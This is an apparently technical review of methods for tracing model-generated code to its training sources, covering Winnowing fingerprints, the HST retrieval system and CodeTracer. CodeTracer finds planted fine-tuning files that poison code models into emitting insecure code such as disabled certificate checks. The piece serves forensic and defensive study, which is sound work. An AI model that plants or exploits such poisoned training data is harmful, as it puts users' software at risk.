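Running each function took two to five minutes, so Meeus and colleagues also tried using language models to judge whether two functions were equivalent. The best judge found 68% of the matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. Measures of shared text found 26% to 29% of the matches at the same false-positive rate. Because fewer than 2% of the functions matched, about four in ten of the matches reported by the best judge would still be wrong.

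These rates probably overstate reproduction in ordinary use, because few developers begin a request with the exact opening of a training file. The extra training may also have made the target model better at programming, so some matches in behaviour may reflect skill instead of memory. Models can also reproduce material other than functions. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorise licences, documentation and data structures.

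### How Winnowing compares code

Winnowing, the method behind the plagiarism checker MOSS, finds shared stretches of code by comparing small sets of numbers computed from the code. A training file might contain the line `q = base + name`, and a model might write `cmd = base + name`.

The software first removes comments and spaces, which turns the training line into `q=base+name`. It then cuts the line into overlapping fragments of five characters and applies a *hash function* to each one, which always turns the same text into the same number. The numbers here are made up and smaller than real ones.

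| Fragment | `q=bas` | `=base` | `base+` | `ase+n` | `se+na` | `e+nam` | `+name` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 61 | 17 | 77 | 42 | 58 | 23 | 90 |

Next, the software looks at every run of four neighbouring hashes and keeps the smallest in each.

| Window | Smallest hash |
|---|---|
| 61, 17, 77, 42 | 17 |
| 17, 77, 42, 58 | 17 |
| 77, 42, 58, 23 | 23 |
| 42, 58, 23, 90 | 23 |

The line's *fingerprints* are therefore 17 and 23. The model's line differs in its first three fragments, which are `cmd=b`, `md=ba` and `d=bas`. If these hash to 11, 35 and 66, the model's line has fingerprints 11, 17 and 23. The two lines have three distinct fingerprints between them and share two, so their similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67.

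With these settings, any shared stretch of eight characters always produces a shared fingerprint. Eight characters contain four overlapping fragments, which fill one window, so both files keep the same smallest hash. Keeping only the smallest hash from each window also saves space, since the method stores about two in five hashes on average.

Changing a name alters only the fragments that contain it. If the model had written `user` instead of `name`, the last four fragments would have changed, but the hash 17 would still have been a fingerprint because it is the smallest in the window 35, 66, 17, 77, which contains none of the changed fragments. Replacing every name with a placeholder before hashing would make renaming harmless, but it would also lose matches on unusual names.

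To search a large collection, MOSS keeps an index of which files contain each fingerprint. It ignores very common fingerprints and looks up the rarest first, then calculates the similarity for the files it finds.

### Combining embeddings with fingerprints

HybridSourceTracker (HST), a system from May 2026, uses an encoder to retrieve the 100 snippets closest to the query, then uses Winnowing to rerank them by shared fingerprints. The encoder, SourceTracker, has 300 million parameters. Its developers trained it on pairs of a 60-token fragment and the snippet that contains it, to place the embeddings of each pair close together and those of unrelated snippets far apart.

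The developers took 10 million snippets from the Stack v2 and set aside a tenth for testing. They cut fragments from the test snippets and checked how highly each method ranked each fragment's source snippet among 100,000 candidates. In half of the fragments, they also tried to replace some of the repeated names with random strings. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right snippet always comes first.

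| Fragment length (tokens) | Average share of the snippet | SourceTracker | Winnowing | HST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 0.055 | 0.204 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 10% | 0.219 | 0.460 | 0.350 |
| 30 | 18% | 0.538 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| 60 | 30% | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.896 |
| 120 | 46% | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.954 |
| 480 | 80% | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.993 |

HST did best on fragments of 30 tokens or more. On shorter fragments, it did worse than Winnowing alone, because the encoder often left the right snippet out of its top 100 results and Winnowing could not recover it. The line that builds the insecure command has only about 15 to 20 tokens, so the company would do better to search for the whole function. The results for the longest fragments are less impressive than they look, because 59% of the 480-token queries contained the entire snippet.

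HST is also much faster than Winnowing on a large collection. The developers' measurements suggest that Winnowing takes about 1,500 times as long when the collection is 1,000 times as large. The time for an embedding search grows only logarithmically with the collection's size, and the developers estimate that searching 100 billion snippets would still take milliseconds.

They measured accuracy on at most 100,000 candidates, though. A method that works on a small collection can fail on a large one, as TRAK did when Chang and colleagues applied it to millions of sentences. A random sample of 100,000 snippets will also contain few copies of any one file, so the test hardly covers cases like the web-shop helper, which had forty copies.

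### What happens when the code has changed

Renaming had little effect on HST. When the developers raised the chance of replacing each eligible name from 10% to 60%, HST's average score across all fragment lengths fell from 0.726 to 0.686. The scores for Winnowing and SourceTracker fell slightly more.

OLMoTrace, which looks for word-for-word matches, scored 0.443 on renamed fragments of 60 tokens, compared with 0.896 for HST. These scores may exaggerate the gap, because only half of HST's queries went through the renaming software. At seven tokens, where a fragment rarely contains a changed name, OLMoTrace scored 0.261 and HST scored 0.105.

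The main renaming test changes few names. It replaces only words of at least four letters that occur at least three times in the fragment, each with a probability of 20%. A fragment with two such words has a 64% chance of staying unchanged. A code assistant that adapts a function to someone's project would probably change more names, and might also add or reorder statements. The HST evaluation excludes code with changed statements because it may combine several sources, which would leave no single right answer to score.

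A bigger limitation is that the queries were cut from existing files rather than generated by a model. The tests show that HST can find the file a fragment came from. The developers acknowledge that a match doesn't establish memorisation.

HST's developers also had a language model rate the wrong snippets that HST returned, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the query) to 5 (clearly its source). The average rose from 1.36 for 7-token queries to 2.63 for 480-token ones, while the true sources averaged 3.47 and 4.91. The developers suggest that these similar snippets may have influenced the generated code, which is impossible here because the experiment used no generated code.

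If HST finds the right file, the file's metadata can lead to its author. Files in the Stack v2 have permanent identifiers from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, which link to the repository and its history. The dataset also records each file's licence. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that these records can still point to the wrong origin. None of this works if the training data is secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary isn't detailed enough to search for a particular function.

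### Tracing planted files

CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, starts from a harmful completion that a model really produced. It traces the completion in three steps:

- A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the completion. It records the type of flaw, its general form, other ways to write it, and the offending lines.
- Software divides every fine-tuning file into functions, and an encoder called UniXcoder embeds each one. A file's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its functions and the offending lines. The 500 files with the highest scores go on to the next step.
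- GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with its description of the flaw and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The tests covered three flaws: unsafe page templates, disabled checks of a website's security certificate, and servers that accept connections from any network. Gao and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack for each flaw. Seven used 20 planted files, and the other used 140. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in any of the 24 tests. In tests of the template flaw with 8 million clean files instead of 80,000, it missed at most 2%.

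Every step contributed to this result. On the template flaw, CodeTracer without the description of the flaw missed 31% to 51% of the planted files, and it missed 40% to 95% when it searched by text similarity instead of embeddings. Replacing the final verdict with automatic grouping of the similarity scores raised the miss rate to between 40% and 85%.

Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 500 judgements on source files.

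### How harmless files with the same flaw were counted

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files in each test. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct after rounding but is weak evidence that GPT-4.1's verdicts were accurate. GPT-4.1 judged only 500 files, so the rate would have been 0.6% even if it had answered yes to all of them.

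In one test, CodeTracer flagged nearly all of the 20 planted files, along with 40 clean ones. Across the attacks with 20 planted files, 56% to 78% of the flagged files were clean, so an investigator who accused a flagged file's contributor of sabotage would usually be accusing an innocent person.

Many of these verdicts may still have been right about the code. The clean files were sampled at random from popular GitHub repositories, and Gao and colleagues don't describe checking them for the same three flaws. Programmers often disable certificate checks while testing and leave them off. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a file showed the same unsafe behaviour, and for a file with these checks disabled, the correct answer is yes, but the scoring counts it as an error.

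It would be fairer to count clean files that contain the flaw separately from those that don't. A code scanner could do most of the sorting. If most of the clean files CodeTracer flags contain the flaw, it is good at detecting the flaw but can't tell planted files from clean ones. If most of them don't contain it, CodeTracer's verdicts are unreliable.

### Could gradient methods have done this?

Gao and colleagues rule out gradient methods because companies rarely keep the gradients from training. This is a reasonable objection to some methods for federated learning, which use stored updates from each of the many participants who train the model together. Other gradient methods can compute new gradients from the saved model and the fine-tuning files, which CodeTracer already assumes the company has.

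In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, one of the papers Gao and colleagues cite as inapplicable, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) save the model's parameters at a few points during training, as TracIn does, and compute the gradients later.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. At up to 2,048 tokens per file, 80,000 files contain at most 164 million tokens. Computing their gradients would take about ten hours on one GPU at LoGra's fastest reported speed on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the company could reuse the stored gradients for every later complaint. For 8 million files, the same work would take about 40 days on one GPU, or less than a day on 50. CodeTracer needs far less computation for a single complaint, but a large company could easily afford the gradient calculation.

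It is unclear whether gradient-based methods would have found the planted files. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that ordinary influence estimates miss planted examples that the model has learned well, a problem Yu and colleagues later found with invented facts. Rescaling the gradients corrected this in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, and their method often found every planted example without flagging a clean one. They tested models that classify images, speech and text, so the result may not carry over to code completion.

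Hammoudeh and Lowd's approach could also help the company decide whether someone planted the insecure lookup. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few examples must make each one very influential. An attacked output should therefore have an unusual number of strong influences, while an ordinary output has many weak ones. CodeTracer's yes-or-no verdicts don't allow this comparison.

### The missing baseline

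None of CodeTracer's sixteen baselines is an influence function or a gradient similarity method. Ten are tracing methods, most of which look for either the input text that caused a language model's answer or the part of a system that caused a failure. Context-Cite, for example, removes documents from a prompt and measures how the answer's probability changes. This can show how a document affects the answer when it is in the prompt, but not how it affected the model during training. Of the other six, four detect suspicious code and two locate software failures.

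Poison Forensics, by Shan and colleagues, comes closest to an influence method. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model unlearn one group at a time. If the bad output persists, it rules out that group as the cause. The method therefore tests for cause, but only for groups of examples, not single ones. In Shan and colleagues' own tests on images and malware, it found at least 96.8% of the planted examples. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it missed between 17% and 89%, which they attribute to planted code looking too much like ordinary code to form a separate group.

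Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on images. Precision and recall were below 69% on a small dataset, and on a larger one the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. This is evidence against the influence functions available in 2021, before anyone had applied EK-FAC to large language models or developed LoGra. A comparison of CodeTracer, EK-FAC and a rescaled gradient method on the same planted files would settle the matter for code, but it is still missing.

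### From a matching file to a cause

Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that the files CodeTracer flagged caused the attacks to succeed. The attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of the test prompts before tracing, depending on the attack and the flaw, and on at most 3% after they removed the flagged files. They don't describe how they retrained the model, but the drop is large and appears in all 24 tests. Removing the files flagged by the baselines usually left the attacks working, even though some baselines removed more clean files than CodeTracer did.

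The planted files were therefore necessary for the attack, as the experiment's design had made likely. The removal test doesn't show whether the flagged clean files also contributed, because they were removed at the same time. Removing only the flagged clean files and retraining would show whether they did. It would also be closer to the company's situation, since nobody is known to have planted the insecure lookup.

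If a snippet resembles a fine-tuning file, the company could borrow the idea of a reference model from Meeus and colleagues. It could give the same prompt to a copy of the assistant from before fine-tuning, if it kept one. This check takes minutes and requires no retraining. If the older model writes the same snippet, the fine-tuning files weren't needed to produce it, however closely one of them matches. If only the newer model writes it, fine-tuning probably made the difference, though other files in the fine-tuning set could be responsible.

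Code that a model has restructured may have no single source. For each Python function, Meeus and colleagues counted the other functions in the training data that had a very similar meaning but different text. Functions whose behaviour the largest model reproduced, but not their text, had 83 such matches on average, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. An embedding search would return some of these matches, but the model may have learned the logic from all of them together.
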